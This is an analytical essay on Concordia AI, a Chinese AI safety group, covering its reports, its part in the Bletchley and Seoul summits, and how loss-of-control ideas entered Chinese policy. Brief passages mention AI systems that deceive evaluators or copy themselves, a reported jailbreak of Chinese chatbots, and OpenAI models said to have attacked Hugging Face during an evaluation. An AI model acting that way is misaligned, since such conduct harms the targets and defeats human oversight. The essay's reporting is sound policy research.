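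China had also just completed rules for ethics reviews of research, which took effect in December 2023. Institutions working in ethically sensitive fields needed a review committee of at least seven people, and some highly autonomous systems needed approval from independent experts before development could begin. Concordia thought the reviews might become important for AI safety if officials enforced them strictly.

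Officials have been slow to use these tools as Concordia hoped. By May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse had found no new binding rules on frontier AI and little information about how ethics reviews worked inside companies. The standards committee TC260 had mentioned deception and self-replication by AI systems in a new standard but included no concrete measures against them. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules still mainly covered applications and their effects on users, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The latest official framework listed dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators but created no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability.

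Concordia found that China wanted international cooperation and clearly preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations. It advised foreigners that cooperation would depend on choosing the right forum. China signed the Bletchley Declaration nine days after the report came out, so it was willing to cooperate outside the UN as well. In March 2024, China was one of more than 120 countries that co-sponsored a US-initiated UN resolution on AI.

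### Following one claim to its Chinese source

In the executive summary, Concordia wrote that the Chinese government had "indicated interest in maintaining human control over AI systems" and in preventing extremist groups from misusing them. Both points appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, five days before the report came out.

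In the Chinese text, which a Shanghai government website published on 20 October, the drafters ask countries to 共同防范和打击 ("jointly prevent and combat") the 恶用滥用 ("malicious use and misuse") of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal gangs. The English wording that Concordia quoted in *AI Safety in China #4* is close to this. Concordia also quoted a clause there asking developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The claim in the report is therefore accurate, and "indicated interest" is suitably modest because the document is not binding.

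The summary leaves out some context. The passage on terrorism refers to AI technology in general, which includes simple tools for making fake videos that a criminal gang could misuse, but Concordia's newsletter listed it among the clauses on the "safety of frontier models". Just before that passage, the drafters oppose using technological superiority to manipulate public opinion, spread false information and interfere in other countries' politics. Chinese officials were therefore worried about misuse by foreign governments as well as by terrorists. A reader of the summary would learn only about the worry over terrorists, which Western governments share.

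Concordia also suggested in the newsletter that China might be willing to exchange information about terrorists' use of AI. The Chinese text gives this some support, since it calls for more 信息交流 ("exchange of information") in AI governance, but that passage does not mention terrorism.

### What companies disclosed

Concordia's finding that Chinese labs were passive about frontier risks has held up best. Many had published ethics principles since 2018, but these were general and did not address frontier models. The finding relied on what companies chose to make public, so a lab that tested for dangerous capabilities in private would look more careless than it was. Zhou, Ng and Tse admitted in 2024 that internal company practice was "largely a black box".

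Concordia also saw some improvement. Alibaba and Tencent had published reports in December 2023 and January 2024 that discussed frontier safety in depth, and Concordia knew of no earlier major report from a Chinese lab that did so. Discussing a risk well in a report does not necessarily mean that a company tests its own models for it.

SemiAnalysis has since examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and that the results were available by the launch date in just nine cases. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis did not give comparable figures for American companies, so the study cannot show whether Chinese firms disclose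 less than their rivals. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

### Which experts, and what their words prove

According to the 2023 report, a few leading Chinese experts had expressed worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 the risks of frontier AI had become a common topic of debate. Concordia's evidence included conference speeches and the Chinese signatures on that year's two open letters. Singer and colleagues give a similar account of the early years.

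The report also introduced readers to 底线思维, or "bottom-line thinking", a term several of the experts used. It means preparing for the worst outcome, and Concordia compared it to the precautionary principle in European law. It is one of the few Chinese ideas that the summary presents as a contribution to the debate.

Concordia looked for statements about frontier risk rather than drawing a representative sample of Chinese experts, so it found people willing to make such statements, most of them senior scientists and heads of institutes. A researcher who thought the subject was a distraction would have had less reason to give a speech about it or sign a letter. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* has a similar bias, which its author acknowledges, because it covers three scientists chosen partly for being among the most vocal on safety. Both sources can show that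 influential people in China are worried, but not what share of the profession agrees with them.

Zhou, Ng and Tse were more careful about this in 2024. They attributed the new agreement on "red lines" for AI to "a small but influential group" in dialogue with foreign scholars. They also looked at where people spoke. Gao Wen, for example, had warned of human extinction in two articles for newspapers under the Communist Party's main school and its publicity department. These newspapers' readers include officials, so the articles are better evidence of sincerity than a remark at an international conference.

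Even a sincere statement does not show that anyone will act on it, and some critics think this kind of reporting makes China look more concerned than it is. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* (2025) describes using a simple, well-known trick to get weapon and drug recipes from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots, and concludes that practice had not kept up with official promises. *China x AI Reference List* (2025) warns more generally about any claim that "China does X", since even the party-state is made up of bodies and people with different aims.

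Concordia has also published evidence against an optimistic reading, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to reassure foreigners. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety or security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24*, from late 2025, noted that official accounts of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI, and inferred that experts rather than top politicians were still leading the discussion of frontier risk.

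### Surveys of the public

Concordia was most cautious about public opinion. It warned of "a significant lack of data" and described the existing surveys as outdated, small and often vaguely worded. These surveys "weakly" suggested that people in China expected AI to do more good than harm. One survey, for which the summary gives no name or sample size, found that both the public and AI scholars believed AGI posed existential risks but still wanted it developed.

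Concordia concluded from this that the respondents probably thought the risks were controllable. But they might instead have accepted a small chance of disaster in return for large benefits, or wanted China to build AGI before another country did.

The evidence on public opinion was little better by the second edition. Zhou, Ng and Tse found one new poll, from March 2024, by the state-backed news outlet The Paper, in which 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what they understood by "loss of control". The second edition has an asterisk beside the word "seem" in its conclusions about the public, to remind readers that no poll on frontier safety came close to being representative.

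### Who the reports were for

Concordia wanted to correct what it saw as limited international understanding of China, so it wrote for people who could not read the sources. It briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. On 29 October 2023, it released a separate Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier models at a Boao Forum for Asia event.

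The intended readers also affected what Concordia left out. In the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse adopted the summit's focus on frontier AI and excluded military weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security. They sensibly translated 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" wherever the meaning was unclear. But the reports treated content control, the main concern of Chinese regulators, largely as a sign of what those regulators might do about frontier risks.

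Concordia was also reporting on a field that it was trying to build. One of its examples of the new Chinese interest in frontier risk was BAAI's 2023 conference, where it had co-hosted the forum on the subject. Tse, Ng and their colleague Yawen Duan also helped write one of the three Chinese research surveys that the newsletter featured that autumn, and Concordia disclosed this in the item. Both the forum and the survey had prominent Chinese participants, but they are weaker evidence of spontaneous Chinese interest than work that Concordia had no part in.

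## What did it do at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park?

Brian Tse attended the summit for Concordia AI, which says he shared its new report on China with other participants. Little else about his time there is public. The British government had invited Concordia as a civil-society guest, so Tse could join the discussions but had no part in signing the Bletchley Declaration.

### The Chinese guests

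Concordia appears under "Academia and civil society" in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It is one of 46 organisations in that category and one of two from China. The list also has 39 names under industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral bodies.

| Chinese participant | Category | Representative | Documented activity |
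|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Governments | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Spoke at the opening plenary; China signed the declaration |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Academia and civil society | Zeng Yi | Chaired a roundtable |
| Concordia AI | Academia and civil society | Brian Tse | Shared its report, according to Concordia |
| Alibaba | Industry | Not known | Attended |
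| Tencent | Industry | Not known | Attended |

Concordia was by far the smallest of the five Chinese participants. It was also the only one outside the state and the big technology companies. BAAI, Tsinghua University and Baidu were not on the list, although they had much larger roles in Chinese AI.

The British guest list doesn't name individuals. It has 119 entries, and the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended, so most of those listed can have sent only one person. *AI Safety in China #4* mentions only Tse from Concordia.

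### Who could take part in what

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, the first day opened with speeches, followed by two rounds of four roundtables each that mixed officials, companies, academics and civil society. In the first round, delegates discussed the risks of misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and harm to society. In the second, they discussed what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

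Four of the academic and civil-society guests chaired roundtables, including Zeng Yi, who chaired the one on unpredictable advances. According to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the first day's roundtables, his group warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it later proves dangerous. By contrast, Wu had defended the open release of AI models at the plenary, according to Bill Drexel, an American think-tank researcher cited in Henshall (2023), *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. The two positions overlap, since Zeng's group also saw benefits in openness. But Zeng presumably accepted the warning, because British officials discussed the summary with each chair.

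Wu also called for human control of AI and a greater voice for developing countries. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported the same appeal for developing countries and presented it as the Chinese delegation's position. Wu said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

Only governments and the European Union signed the declaration. They agreed to it on the first day, so officials had very probably settled the wording before Tse and the other guests joined the roundtables. The negotiators' names are not public.

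The second day was open to fewer participants. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts separately. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in the session on testing new AI models. China, Alibaba and Tencent did not take part in that session.

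Press accounts differ on whether Chinese officials attended the second day. Reuters reported that they were not included in that day's talks. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post said they attended both days but were not invited to one meeting on AI risks. Both accounts could be roughly right if Wu's delegation joined Donelan's meetings but not Sunak's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summary of the second day names only the British ministers who chaired the roundtables, so it does not settle the question.

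Some civil-society representatives joined the leaders on the second day, but the British summary does not identify them. Others may have attended only the first day. *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on the same list as Concordia, says that the centre's head of AI policy attended day one. There is no evidence that Tse attended the second day's meetings.

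### What Tse did there

Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote six months later, in the second edition, that Tse had shared the report at the summit. They do not say how many people received it or who they were. The report had only just come out, so it was a good time to share it, but no other participant is known to have described reading it there.

It is also unclear which roundtables Tse joined and what he said. The British summaries name only the chairs, and Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* describes the roundtables as closed. Some delegates talked to reporters afterwards, including the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who complained that companies describing their own safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". There is no similar account from Tse.

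The roundtable on the international community would have suited Tse best. Its participants concluded that countries should work together even "where political systems and national frameworks differ", which is close to what he had argued since 2018, though many other guests held the same view.

In the newsletter issue that covered the summit, Concordia AI promised to fill this gap, saying it would "share additional insights in a follow-up article". The next issue, *AI Safety in China #5*, does not include that article. It leads with the agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden on 15 November to start government talks on AI. On the summit, it only recommends Henshall's article. Concordia AI published a post on the Seoul summit the following May, but it mentions Bletchley in only one sentence. The promised article may have been published elsewhere, perhaps in Chinese, or Concordia AI may never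 have written it.

The session that Concordia AI chaired in Hong Kong on 9 December is a better clue to what Tse took from the summit. Concordia organised it around two questions, one about what scientists and AI developers could do and the other about national policymakers and the international community. The second round of roundtables at Bletchley covered the same four groups. Anthropic and xAI, which had joined the British testing session, sent speakers to Hong Kong.

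At the end of the session, Concordia released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier AI developers, written with two Tsinghua centres and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The British government had published its own guide on the same subject just before the summit. Concordia was clearly following the British agenda closely, but Tse could have done that from Beijing because the programme had been online since 16 October.

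### Who chose Concordia?

The British government organised the invitations, but there is no public record of who proposed Concordia. The government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". Concordia met that standard because it had run lectures on alignment and co-hosted the June forum at BAAI. Its report probably came out too late to affect the decision to invite it.

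*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of consultations before the summit, says places were limited but doesn't explain how officials filled them. Concordia says only that Tse "was invited".

Tse already had ties to several other organisations on the list, including GovAI, the Partnership on AI and Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Any of them could have recommended him, or British officials could have come across Concordia's newsletter. It is also unknown whether the Chinese government had a say.

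Concordia had wanted China to attend. One of Concordia's leaders told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that British experts and policymakers had debated during the summer of 2023 whether to include China. Concordia saw the summit as a rare chance to get the major powers to discuss risks that probably required international cooperation. Sunak had to defend the invitation to China against critics, including his predecessor Liz Truss. A Chinese guest from outside the government who cared about the summit's subject would have been useful to him, which may have been a motive for inviting Concordia.

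### What a seat without a signature was worth

Many of the ministers who signed the declaration were new to frontier AI and relied on others to explain the risks. A civil-society guest could talk to them directly, correct a mistaken claim about Chinese policy or introduce two people who would not otherwise have met. The guest's points could also enter the official summaries, which do not attribute remarks to individuals. These opportunities were valuable to an organisation that wanted to connect Chinese and foreign experts, but it is impossible to tell how well Tse used them.

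Governments at the summit also agreed to support a report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Countries nominated people to its advisory panel, while a separate group of experts wrote the text. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of Concordia's staff, was in the writing group by May 2024, according to the Carnegie Council. This gave Ng more direct influence on the report than Tse had on the summit's declaration. It is not known whether Tse's attendance at Bletchley helped Ng get the position.

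Wu spoke for China at the summit, and only the government could commit the country to anything. Tse's seat gave him no authority to speak for China or to make promises for Alibaba or Tencent, which had their own representatives.

### Seoul, six months later

Concordia's part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is much better documented. Concordia says it was one of ten academic and civil-society organisations invited. If that count is comparable with the 46 on the Bletchley list, the hosts, South Korea and Britain, were far more selective and still invited Concordia.

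Tse spoke on 22 May in the ministers' session, which the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme opened to industry, academia and civil society. Concordia AI published his remarks in full, with light editing. He argued that because the future of AI was so uncertain and the stakes so high, governments should take precautions before they had proof of danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Countries should agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate. Tse cited the dangers named in the Bletchley Declaration and five red lines from a recent meeting of scientists in Beijing, including AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without human help.
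2. An international network should test AI systems continuously for early signs that they were approaching those lines.
3. Countries should prepare responses in advance, such as requiring more safety research and closer human oversight until developers could show that a system was safe. Poorer countries should get extra help.

Tse also criticized the interim version of Bengio's report, which Ng had helped write, for covering only biology in its section on the misuse of science. He wanted the section to include chemistry and other dangerous fields.

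These remarks are weak evidence of what he said at Bletchley, because he based part of the argument on later events. They do show that, when speaking on the record as a civil-society participant, he presented the proposals as his own and did not claim to speak for China.

Tse's call for a testing network touched on the main gap left by Bletchley. He wanted it to cover all "the key hubs of frontier AI development", which would have to include China. He told the ministers that at least one major Chinese think tank and two government-funded laboratories already tested for threats such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. He added that several academic labs were studying whether AI could act on its own or help with dangerous science. The evidence for the academic work was thinner. Concordia's notes to the speech cite two papers as examples, both with co-authors at foreign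 institutions.

The leaders had met the day before without China. The statement from their session (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024) lists the same ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing session at Bletchley.

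## Did it represent Chinese views or carry Western framings into China?

Concordia did some of both. Chinese scientists and officials were writing about human control of AI before Concordia was founded, so it did not bring that worry into China. But it described Chinese opinion in categories that British and American researchers had developed, such as frontier risk and alignment, and it quoted Chinese experts who thought in those terms far more than those who did not. There is no evidence that Concordia shaped the wording of any official Chinese document, though since 2025 it has been close enough to some of the drafters to have done so.

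There are four competing descriptions of Concordia's work. One is that it imported a Western agenda, and another is that it reported what Chinese experts already believed. Tse describes it as a bridge. The fourth comes from critics who worry that this kind of work makes China look more cautious than it is. Most of the critics were writing about American companies or AI safety in general, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to Concordia.

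### The case that it imported a Western agenda

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share convictions and ways of producing knowledge. It draws on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and spread its ideas when they take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

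Concordia's early history closely fits the view that it carried Western framings into China. Tse co-wrote a career guide for effective altruists and was an affiliate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Kwan Yee Ng had been a fellow. All six known speakers in Concordia's first lecture series worked in the West, and they lectured on alignment, which few people in China then studied.

Chinese state media have also questioned the motives of American AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the Americans wanted "to embed their advantage into the industry's rules". A critic could extend this argument about American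 companies to Concordia, whose founder translated OpenAI's charter and urged other labs to consider its policies, but there is no evidence that an American company directed that work.

Chinese officials can reject American motives and still take AI risk seriously. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the state-owned China Daily attacked the proposal to slow AI development on 14 September. On the same day, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned, as Amodei had, about "recursive self-improvement", or AI that helps to build better AI. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

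Chinese institutions also borrow from the West directly. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. CAICT, the state think tank that works with the alliance, then asked them to report on their safety teams and tests. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Tse had a post on one of the alliance's committees by then and may have recommended those documents, but Concordia did not claim credit, and CAICT's staff could easily have found them on their own.

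The criticism is stronger when applied to what Concordia left out. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" that directly threatened the country's political and ideological security (Sacks, 2026, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ["What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"]). Concordia's reports treated content control as secondary to extreme risks from frontier models, whereas an official like Chen would probably have put content control first.

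### The case that it reported existing Chinese concerns

Concordia holds that the concerns already existed in China. Its 2023 report said that a few leading Chinese experts had voiced them as early as 2016. Singer and colleagues also find that technical experts were worried about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s, and they describe two well-connected people who took up the question of control early. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, led work in 2019 on a set of principles, including that AI should be safe or secure, and controllable. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 ethical norms on human control.

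Neither of them needed Concordia to point out the problem, but sincere concern could still draw on Western ideas. Huang Tiejun and his co-authors relied on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their 2021 paper, and Tse said in 2019 that Western writing had influenced Chinese thinkers. Concordia was therefore partly reporting Western ideas that Chinese scientists had read, accepted and adapted.

Concordia may also have influenced some of the people whose views it reported. At the June 2023 forum it co-hosted, Andrew Yao began by saying that humans should solve their own problems before worrying about controlling AI. Thirteen months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to Singer and colleagues.

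This looks like a change of emphasis, although Yao still listed malicious people among the dangers in 2024. In the meantime, he had helped convene the International Dialogue on AI Safety, and ChatGPT and its successors had improved a good deal. Concordia gave Yao one of many occasions to think about the problem.

### The case that it was a go-between

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he founded Concordia to bridge the places where he had worked. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested FAR AI, an American safety research group, as its nearest Western counterpart. Tse agreed the two had much in common, but thought Concordia was unusual for its "Asian perspective on the global landscape" and for working with academics, companies and policymakers at once.

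Singer and colleagues describe a similar process, in which foreign ideas about safety spread in China because well-placed "policy entrepreneurs" adapted them to domestic politics. They count Fu, Yao and Xue among the most important entrepreneurs and mention Concordia only in passing.

The best evidence for the go-between account comes from 2025 and 2026. Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, China's first comprehensive one according to the notes to the interview. American companies had popularised this kind of document. Concordia's staff also contributed to a technical report on using the framework to test more than 20 models for seven types of risk.

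In July 2026 Concordia brought together Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, at a forum in Shanghai. They discussed openly released models, recursive self-improvement and global governance, according to Concordia's newsletter.

However, Concordia brought concepts and methods into China, including alignment and frontier risk management, while it mostly sent out information about Chinese policy, research and opinion. In his 2025 article for Time magazine, Tse did offer Americans one Chinese idea, the vice premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The remark is a good metaphor, but it does not provide a method for testing models.

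Concordia was not the only organisation doing this. In September 2026 Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic edition of a Financial Times report on why the two countries differ over AI risk, lists Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance among the participants.

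### The case that it made China look too cautious

Kyle Chan (2026) wrote in *China is scared of AI* that AI safety experts "too often" assume that China shares their concerns. He does not name Concordia. In his account, Chinese policymakers worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, psychological dependence and social unrest. Extinction is not central to Chinese AI policy, and the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn about it as Altman did in 2015.

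A ChinaTalk writer hears once or twice a year that China has become "safety-pilled", or converted to the cause of AI safety, usually after Xi or another senior figure gives a speech about risk. He considers this claim as misleading as the opposite one, that the Chinese are intrinsically less worried.

Tse came close to the first claim in his Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025). The facts he used are mostly sound, but several are less relevant to catastrophic risk than an American reader would assume:

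- Tse wrote that China requires safety assessments before companies release generative AI. Singer and colleagues say that the assessments under the 2023 rules were mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content, and both Chan and Sacks describe the rules in much the same way.
- He wrote that the national emergency plan lists AI safety "alongside pandemics and cyberattacks". Concordia's newsletter had said that its neighbours on the list were animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. The plan may discuss pandemics elsewhere, but the newsletter's version is less dramatic.
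- He quoted Xi's warning to the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, about "unprecedented" risks. In the podcast interview a few months later, he added that Xi had also spoken of unprecedented opportunities.
- He mentioned that regulators had removed more than 3,500 "non-compliant" AI products from the market. Products can break Chinese rules for many reasons that have nothing to do with losing control of AI.

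The ambiguity of 安全, which can mean safety or security, makes this argument more persuasive. A Chinese official can truthfully say that the government tests every public chatbot for 安全, and an American could easily take this to mean tests for help with biological weapons. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had to test for 31 risks and that regulators wanted acceptable answers to at least 96% of a set of questions. Labenz correctly took this to involve politically sensitive subjects. He then asked about the other ways the government controls information, and Tse answered by citing a Beijing rule that bars chatbots from writing medical prescriptions unsupervised.

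It was a reasonable example of regulation, but it avoided the political part of the question. Labenz said he was wording his remarks carefully because Tse was in China. An organisation in Beijing has obvious reasons not to discuss censorship at length in English, and its foreign readers should allow for that.

Labenz came away reassured, saying in his introduction that China did not sound like a country racing recklessly towards superintelligence. He acknowledged that he had never been there and claimed no expertise. He based his conclusion partly on China's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, which does not mention AGI. Tse took this omission as a sign that China was not racing to build AGI. The omission is also consistent with Chan's view that Chinese policymakers think AGI is too far away to worry about much.

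Tse was responding to a real mistake, however. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, thinks Western commentators ignore the variety of views inside China. She often hears them say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party, a claim people use to argue against new safeguards in the United States. Yet a September 2026 report linked to China's internet regulator covered catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and closely resembled a Western safety memo.

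Concordia's specialist publications are also less comforting than the Time article. *AI Safety in China #19* reported that China's annual government work report had not addressed AI safety and that a general AI law seemed distant. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that its own tests showed safeguards against misuse improving while "loss-of-control safety" stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A group that only wanted to calm foreigners would not have published those results. But many more Americans read Time than a specialist newsletter, so the more reassuring version probably reached more of them.

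### How "loss of control" reached Chinese policy

The best way to test the claim that Concordia imported an agenda is to trace the idea of loss of control. In Western safety writing, the term means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese equivalent, 失控, is an ordinary word that people also use for a skidding car. Chinese officials more often use the positive form, 可控 ("controllable"), which is harder to interpret because in technology policy it can also mean that a product does not depend on foreign suppliers.

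| Date | Chinese text or speaker | What it adds | Concordia's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Principles from Fu Ying's group | AI should be controllable | None |
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI should always be under human control | None |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | The same demand, now in diplomacy | None |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Measures to prevent loss of human control | None |
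| January 2025 | Draft plan for safety standards | Future standards on loss of control | None |
| 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | A method for managing severe risks | Co-author |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Mentions "loss of control" | None |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | A warning that AI's development could exceed human control | None |

Chinese scientists did not need Concordia to get the idea from Western books. Huang wrote about machines that could surpass people in 2015, and his 2021 paper shows that he and his colleagues read the English literature.

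The scientists then had to interest the government. Huang, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan already sat on the ministry's expert committee in 2019, two years before it published the norms. Concordia was new in 2021, and there is no sign that the committee consulted it. Tse may have had some influence earlier through his part in the Beijing AI Principles, though that part is undocumented.

The idea then entered Chinese diplomacy. The 2023 initiative asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is almost the wording of the 2021 norms. The phrase could have come from the ministry, so it is unlikely to have come from the Bletchley preparations or the forum Concordia had co-hosted in June, though either might have made the subject seem more urgent.

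China moved from principles to technical standards in 2024 and 2025, mostly through TC260, the national standards committee. After TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, experts from several state-linked institutions explained it in a cybersecurity journal. Those from Zhongguancun Laboratory called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited Geoffrey Hinton and a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Hinton had spoken at the 2023 forum in Beijing, but by 2024 his warnings were widely known.

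By 2025, Concordia had a more direct route to the standards. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory wrote the risk framework with Concordia, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. ChinaTalk calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. In October 2025, Tse said that Concordia took part in national standards committees, without naming them, so he or his colleagues could have contributed to Framework 3.0. But TC260 had already included loss of control in its 2024 framework and announced plans for standards on it in January 2025.

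In 2026 events probably mattered more than advisers or translated philosophical arguments. That July a group of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and Chinese state media covered the attack widely. According to Chan, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited such incidents in the United States.

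### China's answer to the foreign safety institutes

Chinese experts also adopted the Western idea of an AI safety institute without much visible help from Concordia. Britain and the United States announced government institutes at Bletchley. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris and presented it as China's equivalent.

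Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese institute to a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically to Max Tegmark's comment about one. Tegmark had lectured for Concordia in 2022, which helped introduce him to Chinese audiences, though he had many other contacts in Beijing. A month after the panel, the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, until the organisers settled on a network that did not require the government to choose a winner.

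Concordia AI lists eight founding members of the body chosen to represent China abroad on AI safety, and Concordia is not one of them. China chose organisations with official standing. They are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia knew many of these institutions well and could still have given informal advice.

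CnAISDA's founders also departed from the British approach. The British institute tests advanced models and has more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions, and Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it in 2025. They think the Chinese government supported it largely to take part in those discussions. Fu Ying used the launch to defend China's openly released models, and in a newspaper article she disagreed with Bengio about their dangers.

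### Do official texts use the same categories?

Chinese institutions increasingly use Western framings, but most clearly in documents meant for foreigners. The website of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it. The association's Chinese name puts "Development" before "Safety".

A document that CnAISDA distributed at its launch has similar differences between its Chinese and English versions, which Singer and colleagues reprint side by side. The English version proposes thresholds that would trigger a warning about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version calls for 预警 ("early warning") about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold is a defined level of danger at which a developer must act, and is central to the safety frameworks of Western companies.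 The document's Chinese authors may have regarded the difference as minor, but a foreign specialist reading only the English would think they had adopted the use of thresholds as well as the concern about catastrophic risks.

However, the Chinese text includes 灾难性或生存性风险 ("catastrophic or survival risks") and 红线 ("red lines"), so Chinese readers also got the most alarming part of the message.

Framework 3.0 presents the same problem. It came out in both Chinese and English, and Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, that Beijing wanted Western readers to see it. Thorbecke quotes a warning about AI's "self-accelerating trend", while the Bloomberg news report in The Straits Times uses "recursive self-improvement". The drafters may have used both phrases. "Recursive self-improvement" is an established term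 in Western safety debates, but "self-accelerating trend" could describe any technology that speeds up its own development.

Documents for Chinese readers are better evidence of what officials think. According to Singer and colleagues, after the party leadership's decision in 2024, a senior official from Jiangsu province called in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 meeting on AI called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Both suggest that Western safety categories had some influence within China, but neither explains how people might lose control of AI.

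Chinese authors combine those categories with others. In a December 2024 essay on AI and national security, for example, researchers at a think tank close to the security services recommended preventing the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as a British or American safety researcher would. But they also listed China's falling behind other countries as a risk and, according to Concordia AI, did not explicitly discuss loss of control. A government that sees slow progress as a security risk can believe in AI safety and still want to speed up AI development.

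Concordia reported the essay accurately and pointed out the omission. Its broader reports defined frontier safety more narrowly, so that falling behind did not count as a safety risk. This makes China easier to compare with Britain or the United States, but it separates arguments that Chinese authors often make together.

### Are the quoted experts typical?

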